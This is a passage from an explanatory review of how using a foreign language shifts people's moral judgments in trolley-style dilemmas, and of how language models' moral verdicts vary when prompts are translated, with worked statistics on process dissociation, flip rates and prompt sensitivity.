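|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man off the footbridge | 1.53 | 2.04 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Keep the money from the wallet | 1.90 | 2.42 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Smother the baby | 2.18 | 2.63 | 0.45 | No |
| Divert the trolley | 3.67 | 3.87 | 0.20 | No |

The wallet result fits the rule account, since keeping the money breaks a rule without using force on anyone. The crying baby result is harder to fit, because smothering a child also breaks a rule, yet the language gap there wasn't reliable. Geipel and colleagues suggested that readers in both languages noticed that the soldiers would kill the baby anyway. But the result may not need a special explanation. The baby's gap of 0.45 is almost as large as the two reliable ones, and a direct test found no reliable difference in the size of the language gap across the four actions.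 The study had too few people to show which kinds of action the effect depends on.

*Why Using a Foreign Language Changes Our Choices*, a doctoral dissertation (Hayakawa, 2017), describes separate experiments in which Geipel and colleagues asked people to judge wrongdoing that saves nobody. People using a foreign language were more lenient towards someone who sold a defective car or cut in line, and towards taboo acts such as eating a dead dog. A greater concern for the total outcome can't explain this leniency, because these acts bring no larger benefit. The leniency towards taboo acts appeared only in the more emotional stories, which the emotion account would also predict.

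*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* reports that people using a foreign language found "black lies", which violate social norms, more acceptable, but "white lies", which conform to them, less acceptable. This pattern fits the rule account better than general leniency, which would make both kinds of lie more acceptable. If social norms mattered less to people, they would judge the forbidden lie less harshly and also see less reason to excuse the polite one. However, in the meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the average effect on everyday moral judgments was too small to distinguish from zero.

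### Distance and poor comprehension

Readers' assumptions about nationality don't seem to fully explain the effect. A Spanish student who reads a dilemma in English may picture English-speaking strangers in another country, and people may find it easier to sacrifice an outsider, but then the effect should disappear when the text gives everyone's nationality. In Corey and colleagues' experiment, the foreign language raised acceptance of the sacrifice whether the five people on the track were Spanish or American. Hayakawa adds that Geipel and colleagues found milder judgments even when they told readers that the events happened in their own country and involved their compatriots.

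These tests count against an explanation based on nationality, but a story can also seem remote because the reader doesn't picture it clearly. In Hayakawa's experiments, people using a foreign language formed less vivid mental images, and the loss of vividness partly explained the change in their choices. A faint image of a man falling could provoke less emotion than a vivid one, so this version of the distance account overlaps with the emotion account.

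One way poor comprehension could matter is that readers who don't understand a dilemma may guess, although Costa and colleagues' switch results already made widespread guessing unlikely. Geipel and colleagues added an easy, non-moral question about whether to travel to a meeting on a punctual train or a bus that is occasionally several hours late. When the Italian students read the question in Italian, 87% approved of taking the train, compared with 92% when they read it in a foreign language. Hayakawa notes one exception in the wider literature, an experiment by Nakamura in which the answers did appear to move towards the middle, as they would if people were guessing.

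Readers may also follow the plot but miss details that would have affected their judgment. Detecting this requires a method that can tell whether people have become less responsive to the harm, to the outcome, or to both. A simple comprehension check or a count of how many people say they would push the man is not enough.

### Separating two tendencies with process dissociation

Process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski adapted for moral dilemmas in 2013, uses pairs of stories. In an example from *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues, 2024), a police officer considers torturing a suspect to find hidden explosives. In one version, the explosives could injure many people outside cafés. Researchers call this dilemma incongruent because the rule against torture conflicts with the better outcome. In the other version, the explosives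 only spray paint on nearby objects. This dilemma is congruent because torture would do more harm than good, so the rule and the outcome both favour refusing.

The method estimates two numbers between 0 and 1. U is the probability that a person's answer follows the better outcome. If it doesn't, which happens with probability 1 − U, then D is the probability that the person rejects the harm whatever the outcome. In the paint version a person can refuse for either reason, so

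probability of rejecting harm when rule and outcome agree = U + (1 − U)D.

In the injury version, following the outcome means accepting the torture, which leaves only the second route to refusal:

probability of rejecting harm when they conflict = (1 − U)D.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U. Dividing the second probability by 1 − U then gives D.

Suppose that both tendencies are weaker in a foreign language, with these invented values:

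| | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| U, favouring the better outcome | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| D, rejecting harm | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Reject harm when rule and outcome agree | 85% | 70% |
| Reject harm when they conflict | 60% | 50% |
| Accept the sacrifice when they conflict | 40% | 50% |

In the native language, 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so 60% reject the sacrifice and 40% accept it. In the foreign language, 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50, so acceptance rises to 50%. An experiment with only the usual dilemmas would make these people look more utilitarian, even though their concern for outcomes has weakened. Adding congruent dilemmas would show that this impression is wrong, because acceptance of harm that does little good doubles from 15% to 30%.

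A lower D makes people accept the sacrifice more often, while a lower U makes them accept it less often. If both fall, the two effects can cancel out, so the percentage who accept stays the same even though people are weighing the dilemma differently. Some studies that found no foreign-language effect may have missed such a change.

### More deliberation or less feeling

According to the deliberation account, the effort of reading a foreign language makes people slow down and think harder, which strengthens their concern for outcomes. In process dissociation, this should raise U. If a foreign language instead weakens emotion or access to rules, D should fall.

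Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared these predictions across six experiments in *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* (2017). They tested German and Spanish speakers in English, and English speakers in Spanish and German. According to Peressotti and colleagues' summary, D was lower in the foreign language in all six experiments. U was also lower in three, the opposite of what the deliberation account predicts. The share of people who accepted harm in the incongruent dilemmas did not reliably change.

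Muda, Niszczota and colleagues (2018) found in *Reading dilemmas in a foreign language reduces both deontological and utilitarian response* that both U and D fell. They interpreted this as less concern for all the potential victims, including those the sacrifice would save. That would fit a distance account in which everyone in the story seems less real.

Kirova and colleagues tested 237 Russian students who knew English. They accepted the harm in 42% of the incongruent dilemmas when reading in Russian and 50% in English. D was lower in English by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium difference, while U hardly differed. This study did find the usual rise in acceptance, and traced it to weaker rejection of harm.

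Its results are also evidence against guessing as the explanation. Someone who answers at random rejects harm half the time in both kinds of dilemma, which gives a U of 0 and a D of 0.5. For guessing alone to raise acceptance from 42% to 50%, every student reading in English would have had to guess. U would then have fallen to 0, but it stayed the same.

Guessing is harder to dismiss when U falls along with D. If a fifth of the answers in the native-language example above became random, U would fall from 0.25 to 0.20 and D from 0.80 to about 0.73, but acceptance would rise only from 40% to 42%. A small experiment would probably show both tendencies weakening and no change in acceptance. A result like that of Muda and colleagues could therefore partly reflect random answers caused by poor comprehension, as well as weaker moral concern. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the experiments in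 which D fell and U did not.

Proficiency also seems to affect the two tendencies differently, although the studies disagree about how. In Kirova and colleagues' study, students with lower scores on an English test had a lower U in English than in Russian, while high scorers had a similar U in both. The test scores did not predict how much D fell. Students who reported understanding the dilemmas better scored higher on both U and D. Kirova and colleagues suggest that the extra effort of reading in a weak language leaves people with less mental capacity for comparing outcomes, which is the opposite of what the deliberation account claims.

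The *Supplementary Materials* by Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues report that lower proficiency was associated with a lower U in two of the three experiments where U had fallen, and was unrelated to D. But when the researchers tested proficiency in a second way, based on the competing explanations, they found little consistent evidence that it mattered.

Two experiments also included an empathy questionnaire to look for signs of weaker emotion. People with higher empathy scores had a higher D, and people answering in a foreign language reported slightly less empathy, but this difference was not clearly larger than chance in either experiment. Lower empathy accounted for an estimated 12% of the fall in D in the first experiment and 18% in the second. If weaker emotion causes most of the effect, the questionnaire measured little of that change in emotion.

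Other evidence also counts against the idea that people deliberate more in a foreign language. In *Using a foreign language does not make you think more*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues found that using a foreign language affected neither numeracy nor cognitive reflection, the ability to resist a tempting but wrong first answer. *Deliberate reasoning is not affected by language* (2019) also reports that people reason no better or worse in a foreign language. Hayakawa and colleagues' own results on cognitive reflection were mixed, with German speakers doing better in English and English speakers doing worse in Spanish.

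Even if a foreign language did make people think harder, they might not become more willing to sacrifice someone. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational* (Dias Costa, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which researchers tried to increase or reduce deliberation, for example by giving people a second task. On average, these attempts had no significant effect on sacrificial choices.

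### Adding a general preference for inaction

In the dilemmas used for process dissociation, rejecting harm usually means doing nothing, so a lower D could reflect either less concern about harm or less reluctance to intervene. The CNI model separates the two by adding dilemmas in which a moral norm calls for action.

Gawronski and Ng use the example of a hospital director whose patient, a foreign student, has a contagious virus. In one pair of dilemmas, the director could stop the virus by giving the student a drug that would kill her, which the norm against killing forbids. In the other pair, the student will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment. This risks spreading the virus, but the norm of helping patients calls for it. Within each pair, the virus kills old people and children in one dilemma and only causes stomach cramps in the other,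 which changes whether the benefits of acting outweigh the harms.

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability C, the person follows the consequences, acting if the benefits exceed the costs and otherwise doing nothing.
2. If consequences don't decide the answer, then with probability N the person follows the norm, acting if it calls for action and doing nothing if it forbids it.
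3. If neither decides the answer, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

Each type of dilemma has its own formula for the probability of acting. All four end with the term R = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), the probability that neither consequences nor norms determine the choice and the person acts anyway. The two right-hand columns use invented values, with C = 0.20 and N = 0.50 in the native language, C = 0.10 and N = 0.20 in the foreign one, and I = 0.50 in both.

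| Norm | Benefits of acting | Probability of acting | Native | Foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids action | Exceed costs | C + R | 40% | 46% |
| Forbids action | Below costs | R | 20% | 36% |
| Calls for action | Exceed costs | C + (1 − C)N + R | 80% | 64% |
| Calls for action | Below costs | (1 − C)N + R | 60% | 54% |

Researchers work backwards from the four observed percentages, using a computer to find the values of C, N and I that fit them best. To test whether a language changes N, for example, they force N to be the same in both languages and check whether the model then fits the data significantly worse.

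The table shows that foreign-language readers respond less to both norms and consequences. They act more often when the action is both forbidden and harmful on balance, and less often when the norm and the consequences both favour acting. These results rule out the interpretation that they are more utilitarian, although they look slightly so in the first row, which corresponds to the footbridge dilemma. They also aren't simply more inclined to act, since that would have raised all four percentages.

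Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski applied the CNI model to the foreign-language effect in 2019. According to Dias Costa's summary, they found that a foreign language made people less sensitive to both consequences and norms. This agrees with Muda and colleagues' result from process dissociation, but it is similarly hard to interpret, because random answers would also lower both C and N.

Dias Costa also describes a later argument by Białek and colleagues (2025) that a foreign language can make people more willing to sacrifice someone even if it weakens both their aversion to harm and their wish for a better outcome. In a dilemma like the footbridge, the aversion starts out stronger. If both weaken by the same proportion, the aversion loses more in absolute terms, and some people who would have refused the sacrifice now accept it.

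Under the process-dissociation equations, this could explain the contrast between the two trolley dilemmas. Suppose that a foreign language reduces U and D by a fifth each. If U starts at 0.25 and D at 0.80, as might happen in a footbridge-like dilemma, acceptance rises from 40% to 49%. If U starts at the same level but D starts at only 0.30, as in a switch-like dilemma, acceptance rises from about 78% to 81%, which is too small a change for most experiments to detect. So the same reductions in U and D can produce a clear effect in one dilemma and almost none in the other.

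Dias Costa argues that both tendencies might weaken because a foreign language limits people's ability to formulate reasons. Explaining why a person may not be used as a means of saving others takes many more words than pointing out that five lives are more than one. She predicts that people working in a second language will give less developed justifications even when their decision is the same. Her paper is theoretical, but she proposes a scoring scheme that others could use to test this prediction.

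### Regional languages

Miozzo and colleagues found that using an Italian regional language also makes people more willing to push the man. Weaker emotions alone can't easily explain this. Italians use a language such as Venetian mostly with family, friends and neighbours, and according to Peressotti and colleagues, who include Miozzo, it does not provoke weaker emotions than Italian does.

Peressotti and colleagues then asked whether Venetian and English change the same tendency. They tested 298 people who knew Italian and Venetian and 310 who knew Italian and English. Each person answered the dilemmas in one of their two languages. Because Venetian is mainly a spoken language, everyone in the Venetian group listened to recordings, even those assigned to Italian. The English group read the dilemmas.

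| Group | Language of the dilemmas | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian and English | Italian | 0.739 | 0.365 |
| Italian and English | English | 0.690 | 0.337 |
| Italian and Venetian | Italian | 0.766 | 0.361 |
| Italian and Venetian | Venetian | 0.701 | 0.331 |

D was reliably lower in English and Venetian than in Italian, by similar amounts. The small differences in U could be due to chance. The researchers found no reliable change in how often people accepted harm in the incongruent dilemmas, because the averages in the table imply a rise of only one or two percentage points. The slightly lower U offsets much of the lower D.

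If the same cause explains the effect in both languages, it can't be that people learned the language late or feel little when they hear it. Peressotti and colleagues instead point to the use of Italian, rather than English or Venetian, in Italy's schools, churches, public institutions and news media, where people learn and discuss shared moral standards. A dilemma in Venetian or English may therefore bring those standards to mind less readily.

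This supports the idea that language affects access to moral rules, but it conflicts with part of Geipel and colleagues' explanation, which emphasised the prohibitions that children hear from their parents. Many Venetian speakers would have heard those prohibitions in Venetian, and about three quarters of the participants had learned the language before the age of five. If the effect depended on early memories of being told "no", people should have been at least as reluctant to break the rule against harm in Venetian as in Italian. The regional-language results fit better if the relevant rules come from public life.

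Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation. Venetian speakers rarely hear a formal account of torture or medical ethics in Venetian, and such a recording may sound odd or unserious to them. Even in this group, people who scored lower on the Venetian test had a lower D when they answered in Venetian, and the same was true of English. Neither Kirova and colleagues nor Hayakawa and colleagues found such a relation between proficiency and D.

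The evidence best supports the idea that using a foreign language weakens people's tendency to reject harm, and least supports the idea that it makes them deliberate more. It doesn't establish whether the tendency weakens because people feel less emotion, recall moral rules less easily or picture the scene less vividly, and these may all contribute.

### Switching between languages

All five explanations concern the language of the dilemma. Switching languages between the instructions and the dilemma might have a separate effect, and such a switch is the closest human counterpart to a mismatch between a model's system prompt and its user's messages. Most of the relevant experiments use the two-medicines problem, in which one medicine will certainly save some patients and the other might save all or none. More people prefer the certain option when the text describes the outcomes as gains (lives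 saved) than when it describes the same outcomes as losses (deaths), which psychologists call the framing effect.

Keysar, Hayakawa and An reported in *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012) that this framing effect disappeared when people read the problem in a foreign language. Oganian, Korn and Heekeren (2016) offered another explanation, suggesting that switching languages engages mental control processes that also make people less susceptible to framing. According to *The framing effect in a monetary gambling task is robust* (Korn, Heekeren and Oganian, 2019), the 2016 study tested German speakers who knew English or French and found a framing effect in both their native and their foreign language. The effect shrank when the instructions were in one language and the problem in another, regardless of how well people knew the foreign language.

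If they are right, some apparent foreign-language effects could come from switching languages. Suppose an experimenter recruits and instructs everyone in German, then gives half of them the problem in English. Only the English group has to switch, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading English from the effect of switching.

Two later studies did not confirm the switching effect. Korn and colleagues used a gambling task with very little text, in which participants could keep part of a sum of money or risk all of it. German trials alternated unpredictably with English or French ones. Across 442 people, the share of sure choices differed by 18 to 21 percentage points between the gain and loss versions, whether or not the language had just changed. Switching slowed people's responses, so it took some effort, but it didn't alter this framing effect. The researchers concluded that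 switching may matter only in tasks that require more reading.

The other study, *Change your language, change your mind?* (Langensee and Mårtensson, 2019), gave the more verbal medicine problem to 200 Swedish speakers and unexpectedly switched the language for half of them just before the problem. The switch did not reliably predict their choices, but the language of the initial instructions did. In the terms used for models, this looks more like an effect of the instruction language than a mismatch effect. It is a single result from a modest sample, and the problem measures attitudes to risk rather than moral rules.

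For moral dilemmas, the closest comparison is Corey and colleagues' experiment with Spanish instructions. All participants read the footbridge dilemma after a switch dilemma in the other language, and the foreign-language effect still appeared. It also appeared in Geipel and colleagues' first study, where each questionnaire was in one language throughout, so switching languages can't be its only cause. To isolate the effect of a mismatch between the language of the instructions and that of the dilemma, Corey and colleagues would also have needed groups with English instructions. Even then, the comparison with a model would be loose, because a person reads the instructions once, while a model processes its system prompt again for every answer.

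## What happens when the whole prompt is translated

The simplest way to test a model for a language effect is to translate a dilemma and its instructions together, give each version to the same model and compare the answers. One conversation might be entirely in English and another entirely in Arabic, much as Costa and colleagues' participants had everything in one language. If the model would throw the switch in English but not in Arabic, its verdict has flipped. The flip rate is the share of dilemmas in which this happens.

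Many studies instead measure how closely a model agrees with people, which can lead to different conclusions. A model that never changes a verdict can still agree less with Arabic speakers than with English speakers if the two groups disagree. A model can also agree equally well with both groups even if many of its verdicts change between languages.

### Self-driving cars in many languages

The largest tests draw on the Moral Machine, a website where people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about self-driving cars. In each scenario the brakes fail, and the car must hit one of two groups that differ in features such as age or number. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote 460 such dilemmas for *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) and used Google Translate to produce them in 107 languages. They tested 19 models on every dilemma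 with the two groups in both orders, which makes 98,440 prompts per model.

For every language, they calculated how often a model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. With each of these six preferences as a number between 0 and 1, the misalignment score is the distance between the model and people:

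misalignment = √(sum of the six squared differences).

The score runs from 0 to about 2.45, and a model that differs from people by 0.245 on every preference scores 0.6. Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6, all from Meta's Llama family. GPT-4o mini had the worst score, mainly because its preferences were too absolute. For example, it always spared humans over pets, while people sometimes disagree about this.

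Most models' preferences varied clearly with the language, but English had no special advantage. For Llama 3.1 70B, misalignment was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in both English and Icelandic, and 0.68 in Spanish. In most models, Jin and colleagues found no reliable relation between misalignment and a language's number of speakers, although that number is only a rough guide to how much training text exists in the language.

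Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, used 6,500 scenarios in ten languages. They used the website's translations and asked native speakers to translate the system prompt, which told the model that it was a self-driving car and must type only "1" or "2". They then estimated how much each of nine features changed a group's chance of being spared, and compared these estimates with the human ones. They measured error as the square root of the average squared difference.

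The error was 0.30 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and 0.67 for Llama 3 70B. Three models that chose roughly at random had errors between 0.32 and 0.34, lower than the 0.39 of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a low error does not mean that a model shares people's preferences. The preferences of the four models that did have them varied by language, but not in the cultural pattern that the Moral Machine had found among people.

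The two studies got very different results for Llama 3 70B. It was one of the three models closest to people in the test by Jin and colleagues, but the furthest from them in the test by Vida and colleagues. There it spared smaller groups over larger ones and pets over humans, the reverse of what people usually prefer. The question format may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about whom the car "should save", while Vida and colleagues had it choose between two scenarios in which someone dies. In the second format, a model that typed the number of the group it wanted to save would have sent the car into that group. The model preferred smaller groups and pets in all three language groups that Vida and colleagues compared, so its answers differed more between the two studies than between languages in the study by Vida and colleagues.

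### English, Chinese and local judgments

If a benchmark consists of English scenarios judged by English speakers, a model may do best in English for that reason alone. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, therefore used benchmarks of three origins. MoralExceptQA, with 148 cases in which breaking a rule may be acceptable, and the much larger ETHICS are English. CMoralEval, from which they used 6,072 items, is Chinese. They machine-translated these three into the other languages they tested, from a set of six: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. UniMoral needed no translation because it has 194 dilemmas in each language, judged by speakers of that language.

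They tested 13 downloadable models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote the instructions in the same language as the dilemma and asked for step-by-step reasoning and a verdict in a strict, machine-readable format. They measured agreement with a weighted F1 score. For each possible answer, this score combines how often a model is right when it gives that answer with the share of cases calling for that answer that it identifies, and then it averages the results across answers. A perfect score is 1. If two answers are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5 and giving the same answer every time scores about 0.33.

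These are the averages over the 13 models, calculated from the published scores:

| Benchmark | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralExceptQA (English judgments) | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CMoralEval (Chinese judgments) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| UniMoral (judgments from each language) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

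Farid and colleagues conclude that English generally does best regardless of where the judgments come from, but their evidence for this is weak when the judgments are Chinese. On CMoralEval, which uses Chinese judgments, their text puts Russian first, while the scores in their table average 0.517 for English and 0.509 for Russian. Both averages are close to what guessing would achieve. English scored higher than Chinese in only six of the 13 models. Its higher average comes from three of the four Google Gemma models, which scored between 0.70 and 0.82 in English. Without the four Gemma models, the averages are 0.44 in English and 0.48 in Chinese.

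The English lead on UniMoral is larger, but it does not hold in every model. English was the best language in five of the 13 models and tied for best in another. In Llama 3.3 70B, all six languages scored between 0.67 and 0.76, with Arabic first and English third. The other languages have lower averages partly because some models scored very low in them. Arabic scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.90, while no model scored below 0.64 in English.

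A score of 0.13 is hard to explain as a different moral outlook, since even a model that ignored the dilemma would usually do better. The model may have failed to give its verdict in the required format. In the one dilemma that Farid and colleagues present in detail, the Hindi response contained no verdict that their software could read. If they counted such responses as wrong, some of the low scores in Hindi and Arabic reflect a failure to follow the format. That would also help explain why Jin and colleagues, who had models complete an answer already begun for them, found no such disadvantage for these languages.

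UniMoral avoids translation errors, but if speakers of each language judged their own dilemmas, the Hindi score may be lower because the Hindi dilemmas are harder or because the Hindi-speaking judges disagreed more.

Flip rates give more direct evidence that verdicts change. On the English benchmarks, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish verdicts in 18% of cases, from the Russian in 20% and from the Chinese in 21%. On CMoralEval, English and Chinese verdicts differed in 18% of cases. The reported rates for UniMoral were lower, between 9% and 13% among English, Spanish and Russian, yet the average Russian score was 0.18 below the English one. Changing at most 13% of the verdicts could hardly lower agreement that much, so some of the gap must have another cause, such as different human judgments or unreadable answers.

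### Stated reasons and verdicts

Farid and colleagues also compared the explanations that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its verdicts. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate how strongly each explanation drew on ten ethical frameworks and identify which of 15 stages of reasoning it contained. An expert checked 40 of the explanations, half in English and half in Hindi, and mostly agreed with Llama's labels.

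Utilitarian reasoning was the most common framework in five of the six languages, with 38% to 56% of the total weight. In Hindi, deontological reasoning was the most common, at 38%. The stages of reasoning were also similar across languages. In all six, the explanations usually identified the problem and applied an ethical framework to it, although the Arabic explanations discussed the people affected more often than the others did. Farid and colleagues conclude that the reasoning differs less between languages than the verdicts do.

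The prompts may have produced part of this similarity. The ETHICS prompts tell the model what kind of standard to apply, such as duty, fairness or overall well-being, so explanations in any language should mention it. The comparison also sets the verdicts of all 13 models against the reasoning of only one, Qwen3.5-27B, which had the highest average score. Its verdicts were also consistent in most languages. On the ETHICS questions about justice, for instance, it scored between 0.82 and 0.93 in all six languages. Hindi was the exception in both its reasoning and its verdicts, where scores fell sharply on the questions about duty and overall well-being. The other models' verdicts may differ across languages more than their reasoning does, but the reasoning of one mostly consistent model isn't enough to show that.

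The dilemma with the unreadable Hindi answer also shows why a flipped verdict doesn't have to reflect different values. Someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself. The model accepted this explanation in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic, on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing with her would be pointless. That is a reason to stop exercising with her, so the Arabic verdict looks more like confusion than moral disagreement.

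If a model adopts the values of the people whose language it uses, its choices should follow those values. Farid and colleagues tested this on UniMoral, where the judges had also answered a questionnaire about their moral values. Concern for care (compassion and avoiding harm) did not reliably predict the model's choices in any of the six languages. Other values predicted choices in some languages, but with no consistent pattern.

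### Tracing answers to training text

A model could give different verdicts in different languages because it repeats different texts from its training data. To test this, Farid and colleagues used OLMo-2-32B, whose training data are public, and OLMoTrace, a tool that searches those data for word-for-word matches with passages in the model's output. They ran OLMoTrace on 26,382 English responses, 6,072 Chinese responses to CMoralEval, and 970 responses to UniMoral in the five languages other than English.

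About 3% of the words in the English responses were part of such matches with the training data, and the figures in the other languages were similarly low. Most of the matching text was in the step-by-step reasoning, and only about 1% of it was in the verdict. Correct and incorrect responses overlapped with the training data equally. These results suggest that the model doesn't copy its verdicts, but the search limited the density of matches to 0.05, so a figure much higher than 3% may have been impossible. A model can also absorb a moral view from many texts without copying a sentence from any of them.

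The matching documents differed between languages. Among matches with a web address, about 97% of those for English responses were in English, and about 89% of those for Chinese responses were in Chinese. The most frequent match for English was a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management. For Chinese, it was an article about executives' self-interest on a site that helps students with assignments. Farid and colleagues say that these matches don't show which documents caused a judgment. OLMo-2's training text was mostly English, so it may be a poor guide to models trained for many languages.

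### Ratings of contested topics

Researchers have also asked models for opinions on contested topics instead of verdicts on dilemmas. In an informal test in 2026, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6) scored topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society." Each model was asked 20 times about every topic in each of four languages. With Arabic prompts, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality changed less. Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi.

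The two larger models varied more between languages, with average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 points, compared with 4.2 for each of the smaller ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so it doesn't show that more capable models are more sensitive to language. The changes with Arabic prompts are more interesting because they went in similar directions in several models. But the question doesn't specify a society, so a model may take an Arabic question to be about an Arabic-speaking one. A lower score could then be partly a description of local opinion.

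A similar assumption about the user appears in *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (Basu, Kolari and Yu, 2025), which translated 500 questions into five languages. When asked in Chinese what was legal, the Chinese model Qwen3 answered according to Chinese law. The scores on moral questions show little about whether verdicts changed between languages, because the rubric covered each answer's justification as well as its conclusion. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models tested. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all averaged at least 4.97 out of 5, which leaves almost no room for a difference between languages.

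*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026), from the IMT School in Lucca, compared GPT-4o-mini, by then an old model, with international surveys of values. Using the surveys' own wording in each language, the researchers asked the model to rate how justifiable 13 actions were on a scale from 1 to 10, including tax cheating, divorce, euthanasia and political violence. They averaged ten answers for each item and language, then combined the results for the languages spoken in each country to compare the model with that country's population.

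The model's answers varied between languages but did not preserve the differences between countries. It agreed most with the population in English-speaking and Western European countries. In almost every country, it condemned tax cheating and similar acts more strongly than people did. On divorce, abortion and other personal matters, its answers in all languages stayed close to the range found in Western countries. On political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's did.

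Part of this result follows from the design. The prompts did not name a country, so the model could not distinguish Argentina from Chile, since everyone in both countries took the survey in Spanish. The variation between languages also needs a baseline. Vicario and colleagues measured the distance between two languages by squaring the difference on each item, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Random variation alone makes this distance larger than zero. If a model's answers to an item have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two sets of ten answers in the same language will typically differ by about √(2/10) = 0.45 points. Only distances clearly above this baseline would suggest that the language matters.

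### How much of the difference is noise?

Translation errors can create false differences between languages. Farid and colleagues checked their translations with software that represents the meaning of a sentence as a point in space, and found that different versions of the same scenario lay close together. This check would catch a translation that was about something else, but it could miss a small change, such as "had to" becoming "wanted to", that alters who is to blame. Translation errors can't explain everything, though, because Vida and colleagues found differences between languages using the Moral Machine's own translations and a system prompt that native speakers had translated.

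Refusals and unusable answers can also make results differ between languages. In the test by Vida and colleagues, 1% of the 13-scenario sessions in English had at least one blocked or invalid answer, compared with 30% in Korean and 38% in Arabic. Gemini blocked many of the Arabic prompts as dangerous. If a model tends to refuse certain kinds of dilemma, the Arabic results will come from a different selection of dilemmas than the English ones. The model's average preferences could then differ between the languages even if it never changed a verdict.

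Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. If a model gives one of two answers with probability p, two runs will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Even a model that gives the same answer 90% of the time will give different answers in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs of runs. Experimenters can remove most of this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, as both Jin and colleagues and Vida and colleagues did, or average it out by asking repeatedly.

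Neither remedy helps with a model's sensitivity to wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an English-only study in which Takemoto had given Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. They first found that, because of the way he had generated the dilemmas, answering "Case 1" spared the larger group three times as often as answering "Case 2", so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favor saving more lives. After correcting this, they changed the prompt in ways that should not affect a moral judgment and counted how many verdicts flipped.

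| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two labels change places | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| The two outcomes change places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Three # signs separate the sections | 22% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| "Better for you" replaces "better for autonomous driving" | 14% | 11% | 36% | 14% |

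Llama 3.1 70B gave the same verdict across all 16 versions of the prompt in 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the smaller models did so in fewer than 2%. Some of the changes in verdict come from random sampling, because Oh and Demberg kept the temperature at 0.6. Others come from a preference for one answer label. Llama 2 7B, for example, almost always chose "(B)" when it gave a valid answer, whatever "(B)" stood for. The models did much better when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, which shows that they could follow the task. Their verdicts are least stable in genuine dilemmas, which are the cases that studies of language effects rely on.

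More recent models may be steadier than these. But Farid and colleagues used one prompt template for each benchmark and language, so their results can't show how much wording mattered for the models they tested. Jin and colleagues tested the effect of wording on two Llama 3 models, using five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages. Two paraphrases in the same language led to the same answer 81% of the time, so about 19% of verdicts flipped without any change of language. Farid and colleagues report similar flip rates between languages, 18% to 21% for English and its three closest languages on the English benchmarks. The models and dilemmas differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Still, a flip rate of 20% between languages is not by itself evidence that language matters.

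### Comparing translation with paraphrase

A translator who puts an English dilemma into Arabic chooses one of many acceptable Arabic versions, just as the original writer chose one of many English ones. If the model's verdict flips, the cause may be the language or the particular wording. An experimenter needs several paraphrases in each language to tell which. If the language itself matters, the verdict should flip more often between English and Arabic versions than between two English versions or two Arabic ones.

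The difference between these rates will somewhat understate the effect of the language. Suppose that rewording alone flips 19% of verdicts and that changing the language independently flips 10%. Some verdicts will flip twice and end up where they started, so the combined flip rate is 0.19 × 0.90 + 0.81 × 0.10 = 25%. That is only six percentage points higher than the rate for rewording alone, even though changing the language flips 10% of verdicts.

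A consistent change in one direction is better evidence of a language effect than a high flip rate. If rewording moves some verdicts towards the sacrifice and as many away from it, the overall acceptance rate stays the same. A rise from 40% to 47% across many dilemmas would therefore be hard to attribute to the wording of individual stories. It could still come from the wording of the instructions, which every dilemma shares. If the Arabic instructions use a label the model tends to choose, adding 10,000 dilemmas will only make the estimate of that bias more precise, so the experimenter has to vary the instructions as well.

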